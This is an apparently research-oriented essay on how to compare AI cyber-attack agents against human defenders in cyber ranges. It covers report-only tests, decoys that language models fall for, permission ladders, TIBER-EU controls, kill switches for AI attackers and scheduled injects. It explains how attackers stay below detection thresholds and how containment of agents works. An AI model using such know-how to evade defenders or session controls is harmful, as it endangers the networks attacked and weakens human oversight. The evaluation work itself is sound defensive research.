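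Donohue, in *Crude OilRig*, describes the test from the perspective of Red Canary, one of the companies. At 12:10 on the first day, an employee played by MITRE downloaded a malicious document. Red Canary's automatic responses had triggered by 12:48, but the rules allowed them only to notify MITRE. Normally they would have isolated the employee's computer. Instead, the attackers stole passwords from it that evening and moved to the mail server. Two days later they reached a database server and stole its backups.

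No company could interfere with the attack, so every company saw all of it. If a company had been free to interfere, the attack might have ended on one computer, and MITRE would have learned nothing about how that company handles the later stages. Red Canary detected 82.9% of the attack's small steps.

MITRE (2024) repeated the exercise with 11 companies and imitated two other groups. According to Sophos, a participant, the attack had 172 small steps, but MITRE scored only the 43 it considered critical to the attack's success. A step counted as "reported" if the company identified it and gave enough context. It also counted as "actionable" if the report explained who did what, when, where and why. Sophos reported 84% of the scored steps.

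The companies differed more in how they reported. Sophos says it sent 24 emails over five days, while the other companies averaged more than 120 and some sent over 300. CrowdStrike advertises a detection time of four minutes and says it reported activity up to 11 times faster than its competitors, which would put the slowest at about 44 minutes. Companies choose flattering figures for marketing, but these are rare evidence of how much professional defenders differ when they face the same attack. Part of the difference must come from equipment, because MITRE limited what the companies could do but let them bring their own monitoring tools. A common dashboard, like the one in the Swedish study, would remove that part and leave the differences between people.

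The count of emails is also useful because defenders who can't disconnect anything have little reason to limit their reports. Their false alarms interrupt nobody's work. An AI test of this kind needs some penalty for false reports, or the safest strategy is to report everything.

In a report-only design, defenders can't affect the attacker, so testers can record an AI attacker's run in advance and show the same recording to 20 analysts. This has a large statistical advantage because it separates the differences between analysts from the attacker's own variation. MITRE did not need this advantage because its attackers followed a plan. Recordings also remove the problem of staffing long runs. If AISI kept full logs of the Zero Energy runs, it could give them to a security team today and find out whether the team would have noticed GPT-6.2 Astra, and after how many hours. Analysts who know they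 are looking at a recording would probably search harder than a tired night shift, so the test should mix in ordinary days with no attack.

Testers can also use the recording to give a rough score to a defence that never took place. They take the time of the first correct report, add 30 minutes for a response, and count only what the attacker had achieved by then. They can repeat the calculation with a response time of five minutes or two hours without running another session.

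But this score assumes that the response works perfectly. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker recovered even after the AI defender changed every password in the domain. A score that stopped at the first correct report would have counted this as a complete success for the defender. The design also can't measure how well an attacker recovers, because nobody changes a password or blocks its way in. Report-only tests can show whether a security team would notice the attack, the first half of Haigh's question, but they can't show much about whether the team could stop it.

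MITRE's later evaluations of security products put more emphasis on blocking attackers and containing them in real time. But they test software, so they don't show how human defenders would use the freedom to do the same.

In October 2026, human teams at Standoff, a Russian cyber exercise, investigated attacks by both human hackers and AI agents. The account in CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите* ("AI in attack and defence") comes from Positive Technologies, the security company that runs the exercise. Teams from banks, government bodies, retailers and other organisations spent eight hours online reconstructing each attack from the point of entry to the attacker's goal. One of the prizes was for identifying which attacks came from humans and which from AI agents.

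The organisers scored each team by how much money its imaginary company would have lost. They set the financial damage for each kind of incident and decided that good evidence mattered most in responding to a leak of personal data, and speed in responding to an attack that disrupted equipment. This is a more realistic measure than a count of detected steps, though it depends heavily on what the organisers think an incident costs.

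Standoff had the right participants for a test of AI attackers under limited human defence, but the published results rank the defenders. CNews doesn't report which AI models were used, how many attacks they made, or how individual attackers scored. It names the team that best distinguished AI agents from people, but doesn't report how often that team was right. Mentors also helped the teams throughout, which suits a training event but would add a source of variation to a test. If the organisers kept the scores for each attack, they could compare how quickly and completely the same teams reconstructed the human and AI attacks. They don't seem to have published such a comparison, and the other studies here don't compare frontier AI attackers under a restricted toolset either.

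### Decoys

A decoy is a fake file, password or server that no employee has a reason to touch, so anyone who uses it is probably an intruder. The analyst's false contract was a decoy. Decoys don't block anything by themselves. If the organisers add "plant a decoy" to the list of permitted actions, defenders can choose it without having to come up with the idea themselves.

Decoys may work unusually well on AI attackers. This claim comes mainly from Prinos, Brush and Denton, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, who tested 21 language models. The company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports that the models fell for decoys in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. When a model's reasoning described something as looking like a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time.

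The experiment was much simpler than an attack on a network. Each model read 174 short extracts, such as lists of files or web-server logs, and marked the lines it would attack and the ones that looked like traps. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that the models answered in a single step, without tools or memory. Marking a line also had no consequences for the model. An attacker that has spent ten hours getting into a network might be more careful with a file called passwords.txt, but the experiment didn't test this.

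In an interview with Kantrowitz that Horizon3 sponsored, the company's chief executive gave a higher figure, saying that AI falls for decoys 92% of the time. That is the rate for the four most easily fooled models in the company's study, not the average.

The differences between models, whose rates ran from 61% to 92%, matter more for a comparison of attackers. Among Anthropic's largest models, Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 72%. In both families, the newer models fell for fewer traps. Horizon3 concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps, which may be true across different companies' models. If the trend within families holds in real attacks, allowing decoys would make a new model look like a bigger advance over its predecessor than it would in a network without them.

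Decoys can also reverse a ranking. Suppose attacker A reaches its goal in 80% of undefended sessions and attacker B in 50%. A falls for 90% of the decoys it meets and B for 60%, and the defenders stop any attacker that falls for one. If each attacker meets one decoy per session, A succeeds in 8% of sessions and B in 20%, so B now looks more dangerous. If each meets three, and its decisions about them are independent, A almost never succeeds and B succeeds in about 3% of sessions. With eight such sessions per attacker, there is about a 77% chance that neither ever succeeds. Horizon3 advises companies to plant obvious bait everywhere, which may be good advice for a company but could easily leave both attackers with a score of zero in a test.

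According to hrbrmstr, another security company, Tracebit, found that telling AI attackers about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, including Claude Opus 4.7's. This seems to conflict with Horizon3's finding that suspicion made little difference. An attacker that avoids every tempting file also avoids some real ones, which could explain part of the conflict, but nobody has established the reason. Until someone does, testers should give both attackers the same warning about decoys or give neither a warning.

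More recently, Tracebit (2026) tested AI agents in a realistic cloud environment, with roughly ten runs for each model and scenario. That is too few to compare how easily different models fall for decoys. If one model took the bait in nine runs out of ten and another in six, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if both were equally likely to take the bait. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few of these studies include a control with the same security but no decoys, so it is often unclear how much of the protection comes from the decoys.

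MITRE ran into a similar difficulty when it planned to test decoys with human attackers in 2021. Iwuozor lists questions including whether the attacker took the decoy by accident, whether it would do so again, and whether another tester would make the same choice. People can't answer these questions reliably because they remember the first encounter. An AI attacker can, because testers can save the state of the range and the model's notes just before it meets the decoy, then run that moment 50 times. This would show how often this attacker takes this decoy, at little cost and without needing a defender.

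Organisers could use those results to decide how to allow decoys. If they plant the same decoys in every session, the decoys are part of the network and add neither variation between defenders nor human adaptation. If defenders plant their own, a good analyst can design bait around what she thinks the intruder wants. The test should capture that skill, but the attacker's score then depends on whether it met someone who thought of it. A reasonable compromise is to let every defender place one decoy, with any contents and in any location, and to record whether the attacker came across it. This record would distinguish an attacker that saw the bait and left it alone, which shows some skill, from one that never opened the folder containing it and may only have been lucky.

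## Staged permission to escalate

Staged permission, unlike a restricted toolset, withholds an action only until a stated condition is met. Organisers can order the responses from least to most disruptive and set a condition for each.

| Step | Condition that unlocks it |
|---|---|
| Observe | None |
| Question a user | An unusual login to that user's account |
| Disable one account | The account's owner denies the login |
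| Isolate one machine | Two separate logs show an intruder on that machine |
| Disconnect a network segment | Two machines in the segment qualify for isolation |

Suppose the analyst notices the accounts employee's login on the file server at 2:10 and phones him at 2:12. He is at lunch and hasn't logged in to anything, so she is now allowed to disable his account, and she does. The intruder comes back with another employee's password and keeps copying contracts. By 2:40 she has found the copying in both the login records and the server's file log, so she is allowed to isolate the server. She leaves it running for a while to learn which contracts the intruder wants. The ladder determined what she was allowed to do at each point, but she decided where to look and whether to act.

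Permission to disable one employee's account should not extend to the administrators' accounts. Defenders also should not have to go through the stages in order. An intruder that gets in through a flaw in the web server may never use an employee's account, so there would be no employee to question or account to disable. If defenders had to take those steps first, they could never isolate the server.

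### Time, evidence or a person's approval

The ladder above unlocks steps by evidence. Organisers could instead use elapsed time, such as by permitting isolation one hour into the session and disconnection after two. Every defender would then get the same powers at the same time. But an attacker that finishes in 50 minutes never faces isolation, while one that starts slowly faces it from its first machine, much as with a minimum delay. Starting the clock at the defender's first report would fix this, but defenders would again get their powers at different times. If the analyst reports the intruder at 2:12 and her colleague would have done so at 2:40, he would get every later step 28 minutes after she does. A time rule also lets a defender who has found nothing disconnect a whole segment after two hours.

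When defenders need evidence to unlock each step, better investigators unlock steps sooner. The test should include this variation because it reflects skill. Vague wording adds unwanted variation. If the condition for isolation is "strong signs of an intruder", one analyst may think a strange login is enough while another waits for proof of theft. A written standard should therefore specify evidence that anyone can check, including which logs count, how many entries the defender needs and how close together they must be. Software could then unlock the step. However, the standard, like a script, covers only the situations its author foresaw.

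Exercise control could play a manager who hears the analyst's reasons and approves or refuses each request. A person can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but two approvers may judge the same evidence differently. Suppose the attacker takes two machines if the analyst is allowed to isolate a machine at a certain moment, and six otherwise. Given the same evidence, a lenient approver agrees 80% of the time and a strict one 30%, so the attacker averages 2.8 machines under the lenient approver and 4.8 under the strict one. If the strict approver handled all of attacker A's sessions and the lenient one all of B's, A would average two more machines than B even if the two attackers were identical.

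In this example, using one approver for every session removes that bias but only about a quarter of the noise from approval decisions. If the testers assign the two approvers at random, those decisions add a variance of 3.96 to the results. The difference between the approvers accounts for 1.0 of this, and the other 2.96 arises because neither approver always gives the same answer to the same evidence. A written standard that both applied perfectly would remove all of this variance, so training approvers to follow a standard matters more here than using only one approver.

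A single approver also can't stay awake for a 42-hour run, and may become more lenient after watching an attacker take over a whole network. The testers could check for increased leniency by giving approvers the same 20 written requests before and after the test. Raw agreement between approvers would overstate their consistency, because two who each said yes at random 60% of the time would still agree on 52% of requests. Using written requests during the sessions also makes it harder for a persuasive analyst to get a permission that a shy colleague with the same logs would not get.

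I would use a written standard for most requests and a trained approver only for evidence that the standard doesn't mention. Exercise control should record whether the standard or the approver permitted each step, so the testers can see how much the results depended on the approver.

### Escalation in live tests of European banks

Disconnecting a network segment stops work for everyone on it, so many security teams need someone's permission to do it. A test that lets the analyst disconnect anything at once would probably make an attacker look weaker than it would be against such a team. Tests of European financial firms under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) show how this works in practice. Professional attackers spend at least 12 weeks trying to reach agreed targets in a firm's live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*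 (2025) sets the binding rules for firms that EU law requires to undergo such tests, which it calls threat-led penetration tests.

The regulation limits knowledge of a test to the firm's management body, a small control team that runs the test, the attackers, the company that researches likely threats, and the public authority in charge. The blue team must not know, because defenders who expected a test would probably be more alert than usual. Others may learn of it only for compelling reasons and with the agreement of the authority's test managers. This secrecy would be hard to copy in a cyber range, since analysts who come to defend a fictional company know they are in a test.

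The defenders therefore treat the attack as real and escalate it through their firm's usual channels. The control team must hear of every detection and contain the escalation where necessary. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the team should intervene only if the escalation would harm the business or involve outsiders in a way the test can't accommodate. For instance, if defenders shut down critical servers or file a police report, the control team's leader should pause the test and deal with the escalation while revealing as little as possible.

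A test can continue after the defenders detect the attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests that the control team can explain some detections with a cover story, such as a routine local test, or freeze the attack until the defenders relax. The ECB warns that attackers often make the mistake of resuming with the method the defenders have already caught.

If the defenders have seen too much for the test to go on in secret, the control team can propose "catch-and-release" as a last resort, which requires the test manager's approval. The defenders are then told that a test is under way and report what they find to the attackers, who say whether it is theirs. If it is, the defenders can release the machine or account they had isolated, within boundaries agreed in advance, and the attack continues.

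Catch-and-release could be useful in a test of AI attackers, because testers would still see the later stages of an attack after an early catch. Testers could record the attacker's score when the defenders isolate its machine, then release the machine and record the score again at the end. Only the score at isolation measures how far the attacker got against the defence, because by the end the defenders have deliberately let the attacker go and know more about what they are facing.

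However, TIBER-EU wouldn't produce a ranking of attackers. The testers tailor each attack to one firm, the control team can give stuck attackers information or access, and the ECB says the test has no "pass or fail". When the control team steps in, it also changes what the attacker faces, and another firm's control team might have stepped in earlier or later.

Firms also differ in what their defenders may do. Red Canary, for instance, would normally have isolated the infected computer early in MITRE's report-only test, while the ladder above requires traces in two logs first. The ECB's example of defenders who shut down critical servers suggests some teams can take drastic action before anyone senior intervenes.

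An escalation ladder copied from one organisation can favour one kind of attacker, as a restricted toolset can. If defenders can disable accounts early but isolate machines only late, an attacker that relies on stolen passwords is at a disadvantage. Another firm might find it less disruptive to isolate a laptop than to disable an executive's account, and its ladder would instead disadvantage an attacker that exploits flaws in machines. Both ladders are realistic, so a test with either one supports a claim only about organisations with similar rules. Testers who want to make a broader claim should compare the attackers under two very different ladders and see whether the ranking holds.

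### Attackers that stay below the threshold

The main weakness of an evidence rule is that an attacker that never produces the required evidence never faces the stronger responses. This is sometimes a fair reward for stealth, but sometimes it only reflects how the organisers wrote the rule.

Suppose defenders may isolate machines once they have received two alerts within an hour, and each machine that an attacker takes sets off exactly one alert. Attacker A takes a machine every 35 minutes, and attacker B takes one every 65. The defenders isolate A's machines after the second alert, so A takes only two. B's alerts are always more than an hour apart, so B takes seven machines in an eight-hour session and the defenders are never allowed to isolate them. B is no harder to notice than A, since both set off one alert per machine. If the rule had allowed 90 minutes between alerts, B would also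 have taken only two.

Testers need to know what the defenders suspected to tell whether the attacker avoided notice or the rule held the defenders back. They could let defenders request any step, even one that is still locked, and record the requests that the rule blocks. If the analyst asks to isolate the right machine at 2:40 but has only one of the two log entries the rule requires, the rule protects the attacker from then on. If she never asks because she noticed nothing, the attacker was stealthy, at least against her. The testers should also count requests about machines that the attacker never touched. Otherwise, a defender who asks to isolate everything will seem to have spotted every intrusion.

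Searching the logs can show why the analyst noticed nothing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that after a test, defenders search their logs for each step of the attack to find those that left traces nobody detected. An attacker that left no trace would probably escape most teams with the same monitoring, but if the analyst overlooked a trace, her colleague might catch it.

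The threshold can also be part of what the test is meant to measure. If real banks require traces in two logs before anyone may isolate a server, an attacker that leaves traces in only one has an advantage there, whether or not analysts suspect it. But if the organisers made up the threshold, they should repeat some sessions with a lower one, such as traces in one log. If the attacker's advantage then disappears, it was probably due to the rule.

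### When the staff let the attack through

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of frontier AI attackers under a permission ladder. However, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten professional penetration testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Organisations pay penetration testers to look for weaknesses by attacking their systems. One version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. It ran on a mixture of models that newer ones have since surpassed.

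The university required firewalls, plus intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems. The IT staff kept watching the network during the test, but they knew about it and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. Lin and colleagues list this among the study's key limitations, saying that "authentic defensive conditions were absent". The ranking is therefore evidence of how well people and AI agents find weaknesses, but it doesn't show which of them would have got past the university's usual defence.

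Jones (2025) wrote a summary, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, for Gray Swan, an AI security company that took part. It calls the network "hardened" but doesn't mention that the staff let flagged actions through.

The approvals could also have affected the comparison between AI attackers. A second version of ARTEMIS, which used only GPT-5, scored 53.2 points, 42 fewer than the mixed version. Scores depended on how difficult and serious the discovered weaknesses were, so an attacker lost no points when the staff flagged its actions. If one version needed many more approvals than the other, blocking flagged actions as usual could have changed the gap a lot. The gap could also be due to luck, since Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for reliable statistical tests.

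If the staff kept a log of their approvals, the researchers could recalculate each attacker's score, counting only what it achieved before the first action the staff would have blocked. This could underrate attackers, because a blocked attacker can try something else, but it would show which attackers depended most on the staff's permission.

Two companies claim to have tested an AI attacker against analysts who escalated on their own judgement rather than under an agreed response plan. In a press release, Armadin (2026), which sells AI-run attacks, describes a three-day exercise at an unnamed "globally critical institution". TENEX.ai, which sells security monitoring, defended with AI agents and human analysts. The companies say that people were accountable for every escalation decision.

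The release is the vendors' account of their own products and cites no independent check. It reports the numbers of alerts, events and findings, but not how long the analysts took to escalate or whether they stopped any attack. TENEX.ai also reports conclusions on 238 findings and 38 attack paths, the same numbers that Armadin says its attacker produced. The defenders probably worked from Armadin's list at some stage, so these figures don't show how much they noticed unaided. The exercise also had only one attacker, so it couldn't show whether free escalation makes attackers harder to compare.

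### Who can stop the session

Someone must be able to end a session at any moment, regardless of which stage of escalation the defenders have reached. If an AI attacker starts probing a computer outside the range, nobody should have to find traces in two logs before cutting it off. Otherwise, an attacker quiet enough to stay below that threshold could do real harm without anyone being allowed to stop it. Defenders shouldn't hold this power, since a losing team could end the session to protect its score.

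Under TIBER-EU, the control team can halt a test at any time if it fears damage, and it must be independent of both the attackers and the defenders. The test manager can refuse to recognise a compromised test, which gives the firm a reason to follow the rules, but can't order the firm to return its systems to normal.

In the university study, a researcher watched each AI session and could kill the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. Having several methods is sensible because ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and killing one process might not stop them all. Lin and colleagues saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity. Nobody guided ARTEMIS, and Jones's statement that it worked "without human oversight" is true only in that sense.

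Armadin says that all of its attacker's actions ran through Armadin's control layer, supervised by a safety model. This may prevent many accidents, but a fault in Armadin's software could affect the attacker and its safeguards at the same time. The institution under attack would still need its own way to disconnect the attacker.

Testers should neither count a stopped session as a win for the defenders nor discard it. If exercise control stops attacker A in three of its eight sessions because it strayed outside the range, discarding those three would leave only the sessions in which it stayed inside. Testers should report how many sessions exercise control stopped for each attacker, why, and how far the attacker had got by then.

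## Scheduled injects

Besides limiting what defenders can do through time budgets, restricted toolsets and permission ladders, an exercise can use scheduled injects to control some of the events they face. For example, exercise control decides in advance when a manager will phone an analyst about the file server and what he will ask for, but the analyst may respond however she likes.

### The event list

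Exercise organisers write their plan as a master scenario event list. MITRE's *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014) treats this list as the script for the exercise, setting the order and time of each event and the reaction the organisers expect. A list for the analyst's afternoon might look like this:

| Minute | Event | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A user complains that the shared calendar is slow | Answer her and rule out an attack |
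| 40 | A false alarm reports malware on the mail server | Check the server and close the alarm |
| 60 | An employee says someone has opened contracts in his name | Look for an intruder on the file server |
| 90 | A manager demands that the file server stay up all afternoon | Comply, or explain why it must go offline |
| 120 | The printing service fails because of an ordinary fault | Restore it |

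Observers use the last column to know what to look for, but defenders remain free to do something else. The *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, a template on the Massachusetts state government's website, also has spaces for who delivers the event, who receives it, and its expected and actual times. Testers need the actual time because a call that comes 20 minutes late in one session is no longer the same event as in the others.

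ECSO's *Cyber Exercise Scenario Development* (2024), a guide from a European association of cybersecurity organisations, suggests adding simulated news reports and social media posts. It also recommends testing every inject before the exercise starts. Kick advises leaving people enough time between events to react and planning more than one way to deliver important events.

Some of Kick's advice suits training but would spoil a comparison of attackers. If the live attackers fail, the organisers can hand defenders a "paper card", a written notice that the attack has happened, so that the training can continue. In a test, an AI attacker that failed to reach the mail server should get no credit for a success that happened only on a card. The organisers may also add an event during the exercise when the attackers discover a useful weakness. In a test, the defenders facing one attacker would then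 have to deal with an event that the defenders facing the other attacker did not.

### When shared events reduce the error

Let A and B be the number of steps that two attackers complete in a pair of sessions. The variance of the difference between them is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two results tend to rise and fall together. In a crossed design, a strong defender lowers both results, which makes the covariance positive and the difference between them less variable. Shared events can have the same effect.

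Suppose the organisers have a busy event list and a quiet one. Either attacker gets three steps further than its average with the busy list, because the analyst is distracted, and falls three steps short of it with the quiet list. Choosing a list at random adds 9 to the variance of each attacker's result. If everything else adds 16, each result has a variance of 25. When the organisers choose separately for each session, the covariance is zero and the difference between the two results has a variance of 50. When they choose once and use the same list for both attackers, the covariance is 9 and the variance of the difference falls to 50 − 2 × 9 = 32.

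Sharing a list helps only if the events move both results in the same direction. Suppose the busy list includes a false alarm about the web server. Attacker A is on the file server, so it gains three steps while the analyst investigates the alarm. Attacker B loses three because it is hiding on the web server, where the alarm leads her to it. With the quiet list, the effects are reversed. The covariance is now −9, and sharing a list raises the variance to 68, which is worse than choosing separately. If the events affected only one attacker, the covariance would be zero and sharing would make no difference.

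The organisers could use the busy list in every session. The alarm would then add no variance because it would always occur, so the variance of the difference would be 32 however the alarm affected each attacker. But it would help A and hurt B every time. If the attackers were equally good on average across the two lists, A would still lead by six steps, and running more sessions would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

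It is safer to use both lists and balance them like the two versions of the network, so that each attacker faces each list equally often. The organisers can attach one list to each version without adding sessions. They would still find it hard to tell whether a list favours one attacker, because they would have to compare one group of defenders with another.

### The same tip at minute 60

Even an event that looks neutral can affect two attackers differently once they have taken different paths. At minute 60, the employee reports that someone has opened contracts in his name. Attacker A is copying those contracts at the time, so the analyst finds it, and A ends the session with four machines instead of the eight it would have taken. Attacker B came in through the web server and has never touched the contracts. The analyst spends half an hour searching the file server for an intruder who isn't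 there, and B takes six machines instead of five.

A would have won by eight machines to five without the tip, but B wins by six to four with it. Both defenders received the same tip, word for word and at the same minute, but it was true in one session and false in the other.

Organisers can partly avoid this by choosing events unrelated to the intruder's location, such as the printing fault. If they want to include a tip, they can keep the kind of information the same and vary the details. For example, the tip could always name one machine that the attacker controls at that moment. The tip would then be true for both attackers, but it may still be more useful against one of them, and organisers would have no machine to name if an attacker doesn't control any yet.

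### Triggers based on the clock or on progress

ECSO distinguishes injects from triggers, which are conditions or events that start or escalate a scenario. The trigger for a tip can be a set time or a point in the attacker's progress.

Suppose attacker A takes over a machine every 20 minutes and attacker B takes one every 40. The organisers can send the analyst a tip that names a machine the attacker holds, either at minute 60 or when the attacker takes its third machine. After the tip, the analyst needs 30 minutes to shut the attacker out of the network.

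| Trigger | Attacker | Tip arrives | Machines held at the tip | Attacker shut out | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | A | Minute 60 | 3 | Minute 90 | 4 |
| Clock | B | Minute 60 | 1 | Minute 90 | 2 |
| Progress | A | Minute 60 | 3 | Minute 90 | 4 |
| Progress | B | Minute 120 | 3 | Minute 150 | 3 |

With the clock trigger, both attackers have the same amount of time before the tip, and the analyst has been at work equally long. But B has taken fewer machines by then, so the analyst has much less to clean up. With the progress trigger, both attackers have taken three machines before the tip, but B has had twice as long to do it and faces a more tired analyst. This trigger also removes most of A's speed advantage from the score, so testers who use it should report when each attacker reached its third machine.

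A clock trigger suits measuring the harm an attacker does before an outside warning arrives, because the timing of a warning from the police, for example, doesn't depend on how many machines the intruder has reached. A progress trigger is better for comparing how well attackers cope once the defenders know about them.

Progress triggers can also give a better attacker a lower score. An attacker that stops at two machines never sets off the tip and may keep both until the session ends, while a better attacker takes a third, sets off the tip and loses all three. If the score counts machines held at the end, the weaker attacker wins. Counting every machine ever taken prevents this. The organisers could also send the tip at minute 180 to any defenders whose attacker hasn't yet set it off.

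A milestone such as "third machine" is a poor measure of progress for an attacker that goes straight for an administrator's password. If the defenders know the rule, they can also tell from the timing of the tip how far the attacker has got, whatever the message contains. Exercise control can hide the attacker's progress by sometimes making similar calls when it has achieved nothing.

### Using an event to measure the defenders

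An inject can work as a probe if every defender gets the same clue and the testers record what each one does with it. In Kick's example, the organisers order a port scan, a check of which services on a network respond, and expect the defenders to notice and report it. Observers see no reaction, and the defenders log nothing. Kick suggests that a skilled observer or attacker could then coach the defenders, and that the organisers run a similar scan later to see whether the coaching worked. In a test of attackers, coaching would change the defenders during the session, so the observers should record the lack of reaction and say nothing to the defenders.

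Kick's sample form has space for observers to record start and finish times and grade each response as complete, partly complete or incomplete, but testers would need more detail. Suppose three defenders are sent the same report at minute 10, in which an employee says his phone has received a login code he didn't ask for. The first checks his recent logins and resets his password within eight minutes. The second decides after one minute that he pressed the wrong button, and the third doesn't open the message until minute 50. If the attacker has done nothing visible by minute 10, these differences probably have little to do with it.

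This kind of probe measures effort more fairly than a count of opened alerts, because the early message arrives no matter which attacker is in the network. If defenders take 6 minutes to deal with it when they expect the newest model and 15 minutes when they expect last year's, they are probably making less effort against the older one. The probe wouldn't reveal a drop in effort that begins later, after defenders have seen how the attacker behaves.

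Adjusting for probe times can also reduce the error. If the change in a defender's probe time between her two sessions has a correlation of 0.5 with the difference between the two attackers' scores, the adjustment would remove about a quarter of the variance of that difference (0.5² = 0.25). Eight defenders are too few to estimate such a correlation well, so the testers would need a larger pilot.

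A later probe can show that defenders have adapted. At minute 90, an analyst who has watched attacker A steal passwords may treat the login code as part of the attack. An analyst facing attacker B, which exploits flaws in web servers, may set it aside. If the testers assigned the attackers at random and this difference appears across many defenders, the attackers caused it.

Every probe takes some of the analyst's attention, and attacker A can get halfway to another machine in ten minutes. A test with many probes therefore makes all attackers look stronger, especially fast ones. A quick reply may also come from AI instead of a person. Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, interviewed defenders from Locked Shields 2024, a large international exercise, and found that at least one team had used AI to answer users' support requests. Testers should therefore record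 who or what replied.

### Defenders who learn the schedule

Suppose the analyst spends ten minutes on each of the five events in her first session. If the same list returns in the second, she recognises the four that have nothing to do with the intruder and saves 40 minutes. In that time, attacker A could take two machines and attacker B could take one. Even with a counterbalanced order, the test would understate A's lead by half a machine on average, because A takes two fewer machines when it goes second and B takes only one fewer.

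Using different lists of injects for the two sessions prevents the defender from recognising individual events, but she may still learn patterns, such as that the first alarm is always false or that staff phone on the half hour. The organisers can therefore vary the order of events and choose each time at random within a window, such as between minutes 45 and 75. They should still use the same set of lists for both attackers.

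Defenders may also tell each other what to expect. In 2021, the organisers of Locked Shields tried to give teams individual feedback without publishing a ranking, but most teams posted their own scores in the general chat, according to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022). People who share their scores might easily mention an inject too, such as a strange phone call at two o'clock. Running sessions at the same time would help, as would asking participants not to discuss events until everyone has finished.

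A defender can also recognise that an event is staged even if she has never seen it before. The sample review in Kick's guide criticises deceptive emails that were unrelated to the exercise's story and got no response. Similarly, an analyst who knows that the fictional company has no calendar can tell that the exercise staff invented a complaint about it.

### Large exercises that combine common events with free defence

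Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre runs every year, comes close to bounded free play. Tammsoo reports that the 2024 exercise had 18 defending teams and about 4,000 participants. According to Mäses and colleagues, all teams defend networks with the same layout. They get one day to learn the network and then face two days of attacks. People who play ordinary users report broken services, and a team loses more points the longer it leaves a report unresolved. The teams also answer legal questions and deal with the media, but they choose how to defend their networks.

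Keeping services running is worth as many points as resisting attacks, which discourages teams from protecting a network by switching it off. The organisers use special bonuses and penalties to treat teams equally. For example, they may compensate a team that lost points because of a fault in the range. But Mäses and colleagues acknowledge that the human attackers can't treat every team equally, because some attackers are more experienced and some objectives take more effort. The attackers hold workshops beforehand to reduce these differences.

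An AI test has an advantage here because every team can face a copy of the same model, although the copies won't all act alike. A small number of teams would still make differences between attackers hard to detect. If nine teams faced one AI attacker and nine others faced another, the difference would have to be at least 1.4 standard deviations for the organisers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

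Mäses and colleagues also describe a conflict between learning and competition. Organisers can help a team learn by adjusting its tasks to its performance, but a fair contest needs fixed rules. A comparison of attackers also needs fixed rules, because organisers who help a struggling team lower the score of the attacker causing the trouble.

Defence Cyber Marvel 2026, a British military exercise, involved up to 40 defending teams over five days in February. Garside (2026) describes it in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, written for Elastic, the company that supplied the teams' monitoring software. At a scheduled time on the second day, every team gained access to the monitoring data for a second network. Elastic's software could have blocked many attacks automatically, but the organisers allowed it only to raise alerts until near the end, by which time the attackers had a strong foothold.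 They also turned off a memory scan that would have found most of the attackers' hidden programs.

These restrictions gave the human defenders something to do. But in a comparison of AI attackers, the restrictions would favour an attacker whose programs the memory scan would have caught over one that could have avoided the scan. The late switch to blocking would also favour fast attackers, as any permission based on time does. Garside doesn't report results for individual attackers.

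In NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, about 1,800 people from 34 countries defended networks over seven days. Planners wrote broad storylines, and each country adapted them to its own systems (The Irish Times, 2026). Ireland concentrated on its power grid because the electricity company ESB had sent 18 people. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its simulated grid for 10 or 15 minutes, and the other never did. Many other countries' grids went down. But these results can't be used to rank the attackers if countries face different versions of the story on different systems. Alan Sewell, a lead planner, told the newspaper that the exercise doesn't currently use AI.

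Collegiate defence competitions in the United States give every student team the same business tasks while human attackers try to break in. Tammsoo summarises a 2020 study of regional contests, which found that more experienced teams did better at keeping services running, completing the tasks and resisting attacks. Giving teams the same tasks evidently didn't hide the differences between them. It also didn't ensure that they faced equal attacks, since the attackers in these contests put less pressure on Claude.

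All of these exercises train or rank defenders rather than compare attackers. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of frontier AI attackers that used the same event list for each one.

### A crisis game that 115 teams played

A wargame about nuclear weapons gives better evidence that people can choose freely within a controlled comparison. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams, usually of four to six people. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour.

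The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles, some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither. The rest of the briefing was the same for every team. The Hoover Institution has published the game's materials, including a guide for the people who ran it that was meant to give players a standard experience.

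In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. For each scenario, the teams wrote a plan in their own words and marked their actions on a list of 16 possible actions. The list made the plans easy to compare, and the written part recorded what the teams meant to do and why.

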